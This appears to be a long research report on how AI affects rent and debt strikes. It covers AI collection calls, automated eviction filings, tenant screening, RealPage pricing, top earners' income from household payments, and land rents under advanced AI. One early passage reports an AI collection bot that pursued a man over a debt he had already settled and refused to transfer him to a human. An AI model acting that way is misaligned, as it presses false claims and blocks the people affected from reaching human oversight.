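| Shutting the person out later | Copy the court filing and score the applicant | A landlord's decision, which may just follow the score |

### AI callers and human callers

Collectors usually phone before they sue. Altur, a start-up that runs AI call centres, places over 2.5 million debt calls a month, according to Futurism, citing Wired. These calls depend on accurate records. One bot pursued a man named Ben over a landlord debt he had already settled, and would not connect him to a human. It transferred him only after he had drawn it into an absurd role-play, and he then reached someone who could confirm that he owed nothing.

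The best evidence on whether such calls work comes from China. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses records of more than 22 million overdue cases at an online consumer lender. The lender left debts of up to 300 yuan (about $42) to AI callers permanently and gave larger ones to human callers by the sixth day. Debts just below the limit were compared with those just above it, and the AI had collected 9 percentage points less of the overdue amount after a month and 5 points less after a year.

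The lender also ran a randomised experiment on larger debts. AI callers phoned half the borrowers from day two to day five, and humans took over on day six. Humans phoned the other half throughout. By day five, the AI had collected 12 percentage points less of the overdue payment than the humans had, or 120 yuan on a payment of 1,000. The gap between the two groups shrank to 2 points by day ten and was still 0.7 points, or 7 yuan, after a year.

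Borrowers were 21 percentage points less likely to promise payment to the AI than to a human caller, and they were less likely to keep the promises they made to it. Choi and colleagues suspect that people feel less bound by a promise to a machine. Borrowers whom the AI had called first were slightly more likely to be late with each of their next twelve payments. Even after subtracting wages, human callers brought in more money than the AI, except on small debts, where the two were about equal.

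But these AI callers date from 2021 and 2022. They sorted whatever the borrower said into seven categories and read a scripted reply in an obviously synthetic voice. Current language models converse far better. *Following the Flow the Law Requires* (Pornpichitsuwan, Pachtrachai and Kraisingkorn, 2026) trained a small model to follow the legal rules for phone calls in Thailand, most of them about debts, and the model passed 40 of 43 test scenarios, up from 15 before training. *Everyone is unique* (2026) tested a newer AI collector on simulated conversations, and *AI in Debt Collection* (Goetze, Clajus and Stricker, 2026) measured the attitudes of 3,514 people in eleven European countries. None of these three studies measured whether AI collectors get real debtors to pay.

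Newer models have probably closed part of the gap, but they may not close all of it if people don't feel they owe a machine anything, especially in the European Union, where the law requires companies to tell people when they are talking to an AI.

American collectors also cannot make up for less effective calls by making unlimited cheap ones. US rules presume harassment if a collector calls more than seven times in seven days, whereas the Chinese lender's AI was still calling some borrowers almost twice a day after nearly a year.

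Software that picks whom to call may threaten a debt strike more than automated reminders do. Strikers have already promised one another not to pay, so a reminder is unlikely to move most of them. *Algorithmic Decisions in Debt Collection* found in a Dutch field experiment that an algorithm collected more debt with fewer calls than human staff did when each chose whom to call. The algorithm relied partly on collectors' notes from earlier conversations. A lender could use the same method to find the strikers closest to giving in.

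Better collection may also create more debtors. The American Economic Association describes a model of credit card lending in which better collection technology led banks to lend more to risky customers. If AI has the same effect, more people will be in default and might join a debt strike, though each strike will be harder to win.

### More filings, the same number of officers

CollectWise, a two-person company founded in 2024, advertises AI agents for debt lawsuits, credit reporting, garnishments and liens, according to its page at the start-up investor Y Combinator. This advertising isn't evidence of how many cases the agents have won. Ronald Flagg, president of the Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, told Context that AI might help collectors sue fewer people by reviewing their data properly, but he also worried that it could overwhelm the courts. There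 seems to be little public evidence on how many evictions landlords now file with AI, but filing is mostly paperwork, so it is bound to get cheaper.

In the invented 100-flat building, 40 households are on strike and officers can remove four a month. If software let the landlord file twice as many cases each month, the officers would still remove only four households, so the landlord would still need $168,000 in savings to outlast the strike.

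Filing software makes the lawsuits cheaper. Holding out for four months would have cost this landlord $150,000, including $30,000 for lawyers, while cutting every rent by $100 for a year would have cost $120,000. If software cuts the legal bill to $5,000, holding out costs $125,000, still slightly more than settling. But if quick filings also frighten ten of the strikers into paying, holding out costs $95,000, and the landlord should refuse to settle. Filing software may therefore break more strikes by frightening tenants than by evicting them.

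Across a city, extra filings could even protect some strikers, because the same number of officers would have more households to remove. A landlord with faster software might get an earlier eviction date, but only by delaying other landlords. The city could hire more officers, and machines that could clear a flat would increase its capacity to evict far more than software that fills in forms.

Garnishment doesn't depend on officers the way eviction does. Once an employer has the order, its payroll software can make the deduction every month, so a lender with 1,000 judgments doesn't have to send anybody to 1,000 homes. Automation is therefore a bigger threat to debt strikes than to rent strikes, and private borrowers have to stop collection earlier, before the lender wins a judgment.

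### Judgment without a hearing

When a debtor doesn't answer a lawsuit, the court can give the lender a default judgment without a hearing, but someone still has to check the lender's papers. The Los Angeles county court is considering giving that job to clerks, according to *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026). The paper describes an experiment in which 66 law students stood in for the clerks. After 80 minutes of training, the students reviewed requests for judgment in debt cases. An AI tool recommended answers to legal questions such as whether the debt was recent enough to sue over.

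AI that helps court clerks review defaults could help debtors, because a careful reviewer would reject more faulty claims. It could also remove a bottleneck that protects strikers. Suppose a lender sues 1,000 strikers, and a clerk needs ten minutes to review a default while a judge needs an hour for a contested case. If nobody answers, the court needs about 167 hours, or 83 if AI halves the clerk's time. If all 1,000 answer, it needs 1,000 hours. A debt strike therefore depends more on its members answering their lawsuits as courts get faster at processing defaults.

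### A court filing can outlast the strike

Tenant-screening companies collect eviction filings as soon as they reach the court, keep them in their own databases and sell them to landlords, according to Upturn, an American research group. Even a tenant who keeps the flat can therefore struggle to rent another, according to the National Low Income Housing Coalition's guide *Eviction Record Sealing and Expungement* (Hussein, 2026). Evictions stay on the record for seven years in most places and remain public forever in some, according to the Network for Public Health Law's *Eviction Expungement*.

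A striker in the invented building wins $100 a month off her rent for a year, or $1,200. Her landlord sued her early in the strike and dropped the case when it ended. Two years after the filing she moves, and the only landlord who will take her charges $50 a month more than she would otherwise have paid. By the time the record is seven years old, the filing has cost her $3,000. It would have cost her nothing if she had stayed, so tenants who expect to move have the most to lose from a strike. Those who do strike become more dependent on their current landlord, because moving would cost them more.

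Eviction Lab's *The Scarlet E* explains that a family's screening report can also include a stranger's eviction case, because reports can rely on partial name matches. Landlords often treat the report as decisive.

SafeRent, one of these companies, gave each applicant a score. Mary Louis, who had a voucher that helped pay her rent, sued after a low score kept her from renting a flat in Massachusetts. On average, public housing authorities pay over 73% of a voucher holder's rent directly to the landlord, but the score did not account for this, according to Cohen Milstein, a law firm for the plaintiffs. Landlords could not adjust the score. The plaintiffs argued that the system discriminated against Black and Hispanic applicants. SafeRent replied that the landlord made the final decision, but the judge did not accept this as a reason to dismiss the discrimination claims, according to ABC News'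 *Class action lawsuit on AI-related discrimination reaches final settlement*.

In November 2024 the court approved a settlement of about $2.3 million. For five years, SafeRent may not give landlords a score or an accept-or-decline recommendation for voucher holders, and landlords who ask for a score must certify that the applicant has no voucher (Bloomberg Law's *SafeRent’s $2.3 Million Deal in AI Screening Tool Suit Approved* (2024)). The settlement does little for a former striker without a voucher, because an eviction filing can still count against her.

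American law treats a screening report much like a credit report. A landlord who turns someone down because of it must name the company that supplied it, and the applicant can get a copy and dispute mistakes. But Credit Plainly's *Tenant Screening Report Errors* (2026) warns that the dispute may take longer than the landlord is willing to hold the flat. A striker often has no mistake to dispute, because the landlord did sue her. A bill that Ayanna Pressley, a Democratic congresswoman, introduced in April 2026 would keep evictions and rent arrears off credit reports. Congress.wiki's *HELP Act of 2026* (2026) shows no further progress, and she will have to reintroduce the bill when the new Congress meets in January.

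Sealing the court record addresses the problem more directly. Some state laws seal records automatically, while others make the tenant ask a judge, which takes time and some legal knowledge. Illinois lets judges seal cases that were "without a basis in fact or law", according to the Network for Public Health Law's *Limiting Public Access to Eviction Records* (2025). That helps a tenant whose landlord invented the arrears, but it may not help a rent striker, who has usually withheld the rent on purpose. Minnesota, Nevada and Oregon let courts consider the circumstances of the case, which might leave a striker more room. Alaska's courts have limited access to eviction records through a court rule (NCSC, 2025). Hussein's *2026 State Legislative Trends in the South* lists sealing among the year's trends in that region.

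If a state seals an eviction record only when the case is over, screening companies may already have copied it. As part of a settlement, tenant unions can ask the landlord to drop the case and ask for the record to be sealed, but both may come too late.

### When landlords share software

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. In late 2022 and early 2023, renters sued the company and about 50 of the largest apartment owners and operators, alleging that the software had helped the landlords collude. If competing landlords feed private data into the software and follow its recommendations, they can raise rents together without meeting.

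Suppose one landlord with 100 flats at $1,500 a month raises the rent to $1,600. If ten tenants leave for cheaper buildings, monthly income falls from $150,000 to $144,000. If neighbouring landlords raise their rents too and only three tenants leave, income rises to $155,200. Coordinated increases also make evicting strikers more attractive, since their replacements will pay $1,600. But they give tenants more reason to stay and fight, because moving won't get them a lower rent.

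In October 2026, a federal court approved settlements worth nearly $360 million in a lawsuit over RealPage's rent-pricing software (Strupp 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). The settling companies denied wrongdoing but agreed to change their practices. The money is for people who rented in buildings licensed to use the software between October 2018 and November 2025 (Angeion Group, *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, official settlement website). If two million households claim, each will get at most $180 before legal fees. The lawsuit reached far more landlords than any recent rent strike has, but a striker who wins a rent cut of $100 a month saves more than $180 within two months.

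Other cases continue. Several states are arguing in a North Carolina federal court that RealPage's settlement with the federal government does not end their claims (Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*). In Washington, D.C., a judge has cancelled the March 2027 trial date for the city's case (Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*).

Terziev and Gulker (2026) argue in *Rent-setting algorithms require targeted regulation, not new laws* that a patchwork of vague new laws would leave companies unsure what is legal. The settlements do suggest that existing antitrust law has some force, but tenants waited almost four years for them and kept paying rent in the meantime.

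### AI on the payers' side

Tenants and debtors can use AI too. PYMNTS's *Grok Bot Calls Customer Service, but Humans Remain on the Hook* (2026) reports that Grok Bot, an AI agent, now phones businesses and negotiates bills for paying subscribers, who remain legally responsible for the calls. This may save a subscriber money, but it isn't a strike, and a lender could give discounts to the borrowers with the most persistent bots and charge the others in full. The bot might also settle for too little. *EmoDebt* (2025) cites a finding that language models conceded too much in debt negotiations compared with humans, though newer models may bargain harder.

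Help with lawsuits could matter much more, because most tenants face eviction without a lawyer. Legal aid turns away about half the people who ask for it, according to the National Low Income Housing Coalition. A chatbot can explain a summons and draft an answer in minutes. It can't represent anyone in court, and it could harm a case by citing an invented precedent. But if it helps most strikers file an answer by the first deadline, the landlord or lender has to prove each case instead of winning by default.

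Delay usually helps the people refusing to pay, so cheaper lawsuits and cheaper answers to them don't simply cancel out. Rent strikers stay in their flats while a case drags on, and unsecured borrowers keep their wages. Debt buyers also need evidence. In California, for example, they have to support the date of the last payment, and better drafting won't replace records that the original lender never passed on. Courts could use AI to decide contested cases faster, which would remove some of the advantage of delay.

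AI may also help payers find one another. An agent could search property and court records for every building with the same owner, identify the tenants that owner is suing and write to them in their own languages. City Life/Vida Urbana did something similar by hand when it used public foreclosure notices to find homeowners in Boston. But organisers would rely on the same eviction filings as screening companies, so a law that sealed these filings on the day they were made would protect strikers' records but also make it harder for strikers to find each other, unless it gave tenant groups access.

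## How much of the income of the wealthy comes from ordinary households' rent and loan payments?

A strike puts financial pressure on landlords or lenders only if they would notice the lost income. An owner's household-payment share is the part of their total income that comes from ordinary households' rent and loan payments. For the richest 1% of Americans, it was probably between 5 and 10% in 2024. There seems to be no official figure, so this estimate combines national accounts with some assumptions.

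The top 1% is a broad group. In 2020, the threshold was about $538,000 a year by income or about $11 million by wealth, according to the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business.

### What landlords keep of the rent

American tenants paid $776.7 billion in rent in 2025, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Personal consumption expenditures* data series. Figures for landlords' profits and interest are available only through 2024, when tenants paid $740.3 billion.

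| Where tenants' rent went in 2024 | Billions of dollars | Out of $1,500 |
|---|---|---|
| Profit of individual landlords | 163 | $330 |
| Profit of partnerships and sole proprietors | 124 | $251 |
| Profit of corporations | 24 | $49 |
| Interest on landlords' debts | 100 | $203 |
| Depreciation, property tax, running costs and other items | 329 | $667 |

The first row comes from the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Rental income of persons with capital consumption adjustment*. The next two come from DBnomics' *Housing Sector Output, Gross Value Added, and Net Value Added*, a copy of a table that covers all housing. People don't run the homes they live in as businesses, so these profits should come from tenants. The interest is the $485.4 billion on all housing in the bureau's *Net housing value added* series, minus the $385.4 billion on owner-occupied homes.

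Landlords' profit is $311 billion, or 42 cents of each dollar of rent. Cuffy's average was only 11 cents, but her sample was mostly mortgaged apartment buildings, and she counted repayments of principal as a cost. In both calculations, the owner and the lender together get about 55 cents. This agreement is partly coincidence, because the official accounts also subtract depreciation, while Cuffy set aside only a cent per dollar for major repairs.

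More than half of rental profit goes to individuals, and 8% goes to corporations. But this split doesn't show how rich the owners are. A partnership may be two sisters who own a duplex or a group of millionaires who own a thousand flats. Pension funds can also own buildings through partnerships or hold shares in corporate landlords.

The official total for "rental income" is much larger, at $1,114.5 billion in 2025, but $885.9 billion of it is imputed rent, according to the Federal Reserve's *Nonfinancial Noncorporate Business; Imputed Rental Income of Persons, Transactions*. Imputed rent is an estimate of what homeowners would earn by renting their homes to themselves, so a rent strike can't withhold it because nobody actually pays it.

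### What lenders keep of the interest

Households and nonprofits together paid $1,141.4 billion in interest in 2024, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Monetary interest paid*. At the start of that year, about half of households' interest was on mortgages and half on credit cards, student loans and other debts, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Americans Now Pay as Much Interest on Other Debt as on Mortgages* (2024).

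In its *Borrower services* series, the bureau treats $190.8 billion of households' interest as payment for lenders' services, which leaves $951 billion. Some of this only makes up for loans that other borrowers never repay, particularly on credit cards, so lenders' actual income is lower.

Repaid principal isn't income, because the lender is getting its own money back, but a debt strike withholds it along with the interest. If a borrower withholds a $1,000 payment made up of $600 interest and $400 principal, the lender receives $1,000 less in cash, of which only $600 would have been income.

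Who gets the interest depends on the loan. The federal government holds most student debt. Banks hold most card debt, though they pool some of it and sell it to investors. Banks also hold some mortgages, while investors hold others through pooled securities, many of them backed by Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac. The Federal Reserve bought a large amount of these securities after the 2008 crisis.

### Tracing a mortgage to a rich household

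Rich people rarely lend directly to ordinary households. They put money in a bank or a fund, or buy shares in a company that has money in the bank, and some of that money ends up in mortgages. In *The Saving Glut of the Rich*, Mian, Straub and Sufi (2021) developed a method called "unveiling" to trace it.

*The Saving Glut of the Rich and the Rise in Household Debt* (Mian, Straub and Sufi, 2019) starts with all household debt and finds the institutions that hold it. It then finds who has claims on those institutions, and repeats this until it reaches households, the government or foreigners. In 2014, for example, the government-sponsored mortgage companies held $5.7 trillion of household debt, which was 77.8% of their assets. Mutual funds owned $670 billion of the companies' securities, so the paper counts 77.8% of that, or $521 billion, as household debt held by mutual funds. It then divides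 the $521 billion among the people and institutions that own the funds.

The last step uses tax records and Federal Reserve data to estimate how much of each type of asset belongs to each wealth group. For group i, the household debt it holds is:

A(i) = sum over asset types j of ω(i, j) × F(j)

Here F(j) is the total household debt behind American households' holdings of asset type j, and ω(i, j) is group i's share of those holdings. In 2007, for example, the richest 10% owned 61% of households' time deposits (savings left in a bank for a fixed period), so the method assigns them 61% of the household debt behind those deposits.

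This assumes that a rich person's fund or bank lends as much to households as anyone else's does. It could be wrong if, for example, rich people choose riskier funds, but the data don't show which investor's money funds which mortgage.

Between 1982 and 2007, the net household debt of the bottom 90% (what they owed minus the household debt they held as an asset) rose by 39 percentage points of national income, while the top 1%'s net holdings of household debt rose by 12 points. Mian and colleagues conclude that the top 1% financed 30% of the increase in what the bottom 90% owed.

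That does not mean the top 1% got a third of their income from other people's debts. A rich household could finance a lot of borrowing and still earn far more from its business.

### Lending to the government instead

After the 2008 crisis, the top 1% put more of their new savings into government debt. From 1998 to 2007, they added claims on household debt worth 1.8% of national income each year, and claims on government debt worth 0.8%. From 2008 to 2016, the figures were 0.5% for household debt and 1.8% for government debt. An updated version of *The Saving Glut of the Rich*, with data to 2019, finds that rich people's savings financed much of the rise in middle-class borrowing before 2008 and the growth of federal debt afterwards.

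Mian, writing for the IMF (2026), describes the same change in the economy as a whole. Total American credit kept growing relative to GDP after 2008, but almost all the growth was in public debt. Japan's government took over as the main new borrower in the early 1990s, when the country's private credit boom ended. This shift doesn't show how much of rich Japanese households' income comes from tenants and borrowers.

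Ordinary people help pay the interest on government debt through taxes, but they can't withhold that interest in a rent or debt strike. The Treasury pays bondholders the same interest whether or not tenants pay their landlords.

Inflation can hurt creditors without a strike. *Fiscal Policy and the Saving Glut of the Rich* argues that inflation helped finance redistribution in the 1960s and 1970s by reducing the real value of public and private debts. From the early 1980s, the government relied more on borrowing backed by future taxes, which led top earners to accumulate more debt as an asset. On this account, rising inequality only partly explains why top earners hold so much debt.

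### Where else top incomes come from

Much of the income of the wealthy comes from businesses. According to Chicago Booth, Eric Zwick and Owen Zidar found that pass-through businesses generate more taxable income for the top 1% than big corporations do. A pass-through business pays no corporate income tax, and its owners pay tax on its profit as their own income. Many of these businesses are medical practices, law firms and consultancies.

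The same two economists, with Matthew Smith and Danny Yagan, have argued that much top income comes from human capital, meaning business owners' own skills and work. A surgeon who owns a clinic may report $800,000 of business profit, but most of it would stop if she retired. Her patients pay for it, so a rent strike would hardly affect her. But some pass-through businesses own flats, so some business profit is rent.

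Shares are another large source of income for the wealthy. The top 1% own more than half of American households' shares by value. Companies keep some of their profits instead of paying them out as dividends, and Thomas Piketty, Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman count these profits as shareholders' income in their estimates of who receives national income. From 2012 to 2015, undistributed profits were 4.2% of national income, according to Mian and colleagues. If half of these profits belonged to the top 1%, their portion was 2.1% of national income.

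### An estimate for 2024

Estimating what share of the top 1%'s income comes from household payments requires knowing their total income. By Mian and colleagues' figures, the top 1% saved 9.5% of national income around 2012 and spent about 30 cents of each after-tax dollar, so their after-tax income was about 13.6% of national income. Their pre-tax income was higher, and 18% of national income seems a reasonable assumption. National income was roughly $25 trillion in 2024, so 18% would be $4.5 trillion.

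The next assumption is the share of household debt ultimately owed to the top 1%. In 2005 about 69% of household debt was owed to American households, through their deposits, pensions, shares and other assets. The top 1% accounted for about a third of what households added to these holdings between 1983 and 2007, and a third of 69% is 23%. The top 1% had a smaller share of the older holdings, and the government has since become a bigger lender, so the table uses 15 to 25%.

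The wealthy's share of landlords' profit is harder to judge. Half would match the share of stocks they own, but many small landlords are much less wealthy, so the low case uses 20%.

| Payment | Total, billions | Top 1%, low case | Top 1%, high case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household interest, after lenders' services | $951 | $143 | $238 |
| Interest paid out of rent | $100 | $15 | $25 |
| Landlords' profit | $311 | $62 | $156 |
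| Total | $1,362 | $220 | $419 |
| Share of $4.5 trillion income | | 5% | 9% |

Economists disagree about the size of top incomes, and if the top 1%'s income were only $4 trillion, the high case would rise to just over 10%. Gerald Auten and David Splinter find no rise in the top 1%'s after-tax share of income over four decades. Mian and colleagues accept only Auten and Splinter's correction to pension income, and still find a large rise. The Federal Reserve's accounts of who holds wealth also suggest that the richest 10%'s holdings of household debt grew by 15 percentage points of national income from 1989 to 2007, rather than 20.

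The estimate is probably a little high for ordinary households' payments, because it includes interest and rent that rich people pay one another and does not subtract bad loans. But it also leaves out increases in the value of landlords' buildings, and these increases can exceed a year's rent.

The biggest omission is everyday purchases. A household may pay $1,500 to its landlord and spend twice that on food, phones, insurance and medicine, and some of that spending becomes profit for shareholders. If these purchases count, far more than 10% of the income of the rich comes from ordinary people. But people can withhold this money only by not buying, as in a consumer boycott.

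The share of income that comes from tenants and borrowers also varies widely within the top 1%. Someone who lives off a family property company may get nearly all their income from tenants. Zwick points out that billionaires' investments are heavily concentrated in their own companies, so the founder of a software firm may get almost nothing from tenants or borrowers. If AI income grows faster than rents and interest, the average share could fall even if no landlord became less dependent on rent.

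### Who would take the loss

Many people who depend on these payments are not rich. Suppose a retired couple have pensions of $2,475 a month and let out one flat with no mortgage. If they keep $825 of the $1,500 rent after costs, their tenant supplies a quarter of their income, several times the average share for the top 1%. A rent strike would hurt them far more than most millionaires.

Pension savers are exposed too. Of the household debt that American households owned as an asset in 2005, about 26% was in their pensions and another 6% in life insurance reserves. The bottom 90% of households were also lending while they borrowed, and they provided more than a quarter of the increase in these holdings from 1998 to 2007.

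Unveiling shows whose money finances a loan, but somebody else may lose if the borrower stops paying. A bank owes its depositors their savings even when borrowers default, so its shareholders take the loss first. If the bank fails, federal insurance protects most ordinary depositors. Fannie Mae similarly guarantees payments to investors in its mortgage pools, so it would have to keep paying them during a mortgage strike. A rich investor in those pools might therefore lose nothing, while Fannie Mae, which is under government control, ran short of money.

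The top 1% could bear the direct loss more easily than most people. In 2012 they spent 51% of their after-tax income, or about 30% if undistributed profits and other income that surveys miss are included. On either measure, the average member could lose a tenth of their income and still pay for everything they bought.

A permanent refusal by every borrower would be much worse for the wealthy, because they would lose the loans as well as the interest. Americans owed $18.6 trillion in late 2025, according to Economics for Inclusive Prosperity, a podcast on which Mian appeared. A 15 to 25% share of that would be worth $2.8 to $4.7 trillion, and the higher figure is roughly a year's income for the whole top 1%. Banks would fail long before losses got that large, and share prices would fall too. But no debt strike has come anywhere near that size.

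## Would land and housing rents matter more or less under advanced AI?

The rent and interest that ordinary households pay are a small part of the richest Americans' income, but according to an old argument in economics, advanced AI could make land, at least, far more important. If machines make most things cheap, people have more left to spend on things nobody can make, such as land. In *Progress and Poverty* (1879), the American writer Henry George argued that in the extreme case, where machines did all the work, landowners would take everything and workers could not compel them to share it.

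Suppose a shop takes in $10,000 a month and spends $7,000 on staff, stock and equipment, so a shopkeeper could pay up to $3,000 for the site. If machines cut those costs to $4,000, rival shopkeepers would bid the rent up towards $6,000, and the landowner would get the whole saving. But other shops can buy the same machines. If competition between them cut the shop's takings to $7,000, the site would be worth $3,000 again and the customers would get the saving.

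### When machines multiply and land does not

Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, start from an economy in which output depends on capital and labour, and machines can do anything a worker can. If capital can grow as fast as the machine workforce, wages may not fall, though workers' share of total income shrinks towards zero. But because the supply of land is fixed, each extra machine leaves less land per worker, so each worker adds less to output and earns less.

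A simplified example with only labour and land illustrates this. Output is the square root of the product of labour and land, split equally between labour and landowners, and there are 100 units of land.

| | 100 people | 100 people and 300 machines |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 200 |
| People's wages | 50 | 25 |
| Machine owners' receipts | 0 | 75 |
| Land rent | 50 | 100 |

Workers' pay halves and landowners' income doubles. The machine owners receive 75, but they have to pay for their machines out of it. If anyone can build more machines, competition should push the owners' receipts down towards the cost of the machines. This is why Korinek and Stiglitz expect the lasting gains to go to the owners of land or of anything else that nobody can reproduce.

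Workers can end up worse off even if their wages hold up, because housing can become more expensive. Korinek and Stiglitz describe a city where rich people who live off their assets take the homes near the centre and workers move to the edge and commute. In their slides for the same research, *Artificial Intelligence, Worker-Replacing Technological Change and Income Distribution* (2017), they state that higher land prices alone can leave workers worse off.

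Expensive land would lead inventors to look for ways to get more out of each acre, and Korinek and Stiglitz think that in the long run all technical progress might go into this. That would help the economy grow, but a worker who needs a flat now could wait a long time to benefit.

Wages may not fall either. In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) estimate that further automation should raise wages in all twelve rich countries they studied, even as labour's share of income falls. They attribute 16% of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019 to the fall in labour's share. In their proof, the labour share that maximises wages depends only on capital per worker, so scarce land has no separate role. Their result is less reassuring for an economy that is running out of land to build on than for one where people can keep building whatever they need.

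### When cheaper goods leave more to spend on land

Song Zichen of City University of Hong Kong rejects the general claim that automation raises land rents. In *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026), Song models an economy where people buy an automated good, a good in fixed supply (such as locations) and everything else. The total scarcity rent paid to owners of the fixed good is:

total scarcity rent = (b/g)(M − qX)

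M is the economy's total resources. People buy a quantity X of the automated good at price q, so they spend qX on it. The weights b and g measure how much people want the fixed good and everything else, respectively.

Resources that don't go into automated goods go to other consumption, and people spend on the fixed good in proportion to that consumption. Suppose b equals g and M is 100. If automated goods take 40, the remaining 60 goes to other consumption, and people also spend 60 on the fixed good. They can spend 160 in total because the owners of the fixed good spend the 60 they receive.

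Now suppose AI halves the price of automated goods. What happens to rent depends on how much more people buy:

| Quantity people buy at half the price | Spending on automated goods | Scarcity rent |
|---|---|---|
| The same as before | 20 | 80 |
| Twice as much | 40 | 60 |
| Two and a half times as much | 50 | 50 |

Rent therefore rises only if people spend less in total on a good when its price falls. This is likely for goods people tire of quickly. Few people would eat twice as much bread if it were half the price, but people might use far more than twice as much computing.

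Song simulates an economy of identical people in which the automated sector becomes 100,000 times more productive. If people tire of the automated sector's good quickly, the price of the good in fixed supply rises from about 2.8 to 9.9. If they tire of it slowly, that price falls from about 3.8 to almost nothing.

Rent also can't exceed 100 when M is 100 and b equals g, even if automated goods are free. That is only two-thirds above the starting level of 60, so landowners would not take everything as they do in George's extreme case. But Song holds M fixed. If AI doubled total resources to 200 and spending on automated goods stayed at 40, the formula would give a rent of 160.

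The two models give different results partly because machines need land to produce anything in Korinek and Stiglitz's model, while automated goods need none in Song's. Data centres, farms and robot factories need sites, so growing demand for automated goods might raise land rents in ways that Song's formula leaves out.

Song's model has only one good in fixed supply, and Song acknowledges that construction or migration would change that supply. The model also assumes competitive prices, but a dominant AI company could keep its prices high and take some of the gain itself. Song did not calibrate the model to data, so it can't predict what will happen to rents in any particular country. The result is still useful because it identifies a measurable cause. Anyone who expects AI to enrich landowners by making goods cheaper needs to explain why people won't spend the savings on more of those goods.

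Song also warns against treating scarce computing equipment like land. If AI makes each chip more productive and demand doesn't keep up, owners of a fixed stock of chips can lose their economic rent. They keep earning it only if computing capacity still limits how much people can have. A site with a power connection may earn scarcity rent for longer than the chips inside it, because manufacturers can make more chips.

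### Cheaper buildings on expensive land

Suppose $900 of a tenant's $1,500 rent covers the building and its upkeep, and the other $600 is economic rent for the location. If robots halved the $900, competing landlords could offer the flat for $1,050.

That would happen only if builders could add enough flats. Where planning rules fix the number of homes, tenants would keep bidding $1,500 for the same flats, and the landowner's $600 would become $1,050. Cheap construction therefore helps tenants most where builders can get permission to build, or can build taller on the same land.

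AI could also make some locations less valuable. People who work remotely, or who have lost their jobs, don't have to live near an office, and there is plenty of cheap land outside big cities. But they may still want to be near relatives, hospitals or a good school. In Korinek and Stiglitz's example, the rich want to live in the city centre for its own sake, so rents there could stay high even after everyone else has left.

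Residential land prices have fallen in some places during the AI boom. In the group of states that includes Texas, the median value of a lot under a newly built house fell for a second year in 2025, to $56,000, though it was still above the 2012 value of $30,000, according to the National Association of Home Builders (NAHB, 2026). Texas is one of the main states for data centres, but most plots there are not suitable for one.

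### What data centres pay for sites

A data centre needs electricity, fibre connections and permission to build, and companies pay very high prices for land that has them. In November 2025 an investor paid $615 million for 97 acres in Loudoun County, Virginia, or about $6.3 million an acre. NAHB's *Servers Over Shelter* compares this with a county median of about $125,000, with the caveat that the median includes land that is harder to build on.

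At ten houses an acre, the investor's price would be $630,000 per house for land alone, more than the $413,595 median price of a new American home. Builders can't pay that much because buyers couldn't afford the houses. Near Dallas, land along one highway rose within a few years from $20,000 to $40,000 an acre to more than $350,000 in some places. In Elk Grove Village, Illinois, a data centre company bought and demolished 55 homes.

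NAHB lobbies for housebuilders and has chosen striking cases, but other sources support part of its argument. *Data centers muscle in on developers' turf* (2026) reports that a data centre developer paid $31 million for a tract in Northern Virginia that had permission for 250 homes, though a property lawyer quoted in the article thinks such conflicts are largely specific to that area. Real Estate News' *Will data centers impact housing* (2026) reports that 92% of American counties have no data centre and that two Virginia counties have about 19% of all those mapped, which supports the lawyer's view.

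Developers are also building new data centres farther from where people live. The median large data centre due to open in 2027 is 34 miles from a major city centre, according to Atlanta Agent Magazine's *Is the data center boom affecting residential real estate?*.

Buyers spent about $6 billion on American land for future data centres in the first half of 2026, up 79% in a year, according to figures from the property firm Avison Young in a Chinese news report, 财联社's *美国AI算力基建掀起“土地争夺战”地方反对情绪持续升温* (2026). American tenants pay about that much rent every three days. But data centres accounted for 27% of the land bought for development, second only to apartments. By July, legislators in 38 states had proposed more than 120 pauses on building data centres. If some of those pass, sites that already have permission could become even more valuable.

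The effect of data centres on house prices depends on how far away the houses are. *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI* (Alvarez, Argente and colleagues, 2026) finds that growth in data centres raised house and electricity prices across a county between 1995 and 2020. Companies choose where to build data centres, so the researchers had to separate the centres' effect from whatever had attracted them. They used each county's distance from older fibre lines and its share of urban college students and graduates in 1980, combined with the growth of data centres abroad. This helps, but educated urban counties might have become more expensive anyway as well-paid technology jobs grew, and the study period ends before the current AI boom.

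Data centres may reduce the value of nearby homes. Liu (2026), in *The Effect of Data Center Development on Local Housing Prices and Rents*, compared homes within 1.5 miles of data centres in Virginia and Texas with homes 5 to 10 miles away. Medium and large data centres lowered nearby prices by 1.3 to 1.8%, or $6,500 to $9,000 on a $500,000 house, and rents fell too. Schar School's *Home Prices Are Higher When the House Is Near a Data Center* (2025) found higher prices near data centres in Northern Virginia, but that may only be because data centres and expensive houses are in the same places. Liu's comparison is better evidence of how a data centre affects nearby prices and rents, though it can't rule out a wider rise in land prices that affects both groups of homes.

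### What AI pay has done to San Francisco

AI has had a much clearer effect on housing near AI companies' offices. San Francisco's median rent rose by 25.6% in a year, faster than in any other major American city (San Francisco Office of the Mayor, *Mayor Lurie Unveils Sweeping Package With Immediate Actions*, September 2026). The median rent for a one-bedroom flat had passed $4,000 a month by July (Sharon Song, *San Francisco rent prices hit new records*, 2026). A tenant would need to earn $160,000 a year to keep that rent to 30% of income.

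Mission Local (2026) attributes the increase to the AI boom. *San Francisco's AI Rebound Is Real, and So Is the Concentration Risk* (Kaufman, 2026) reports that the AI company Anthropic grew from 940 staff at the end of 2024 to about 5,300 in September 2026, and that house prices rose 29% in a year. *'A million dollars over asking'* (Delouya, 2026) links the rush to buy homes to AI wealth.

But the city had also authorised fewer new homes in 2024 than in any year since 2010, and by June 2026 only 2.2% of its flats were empty and available to rent. If builders had been adding homes quickly, the same newcomers would probably have pushed rents up less.

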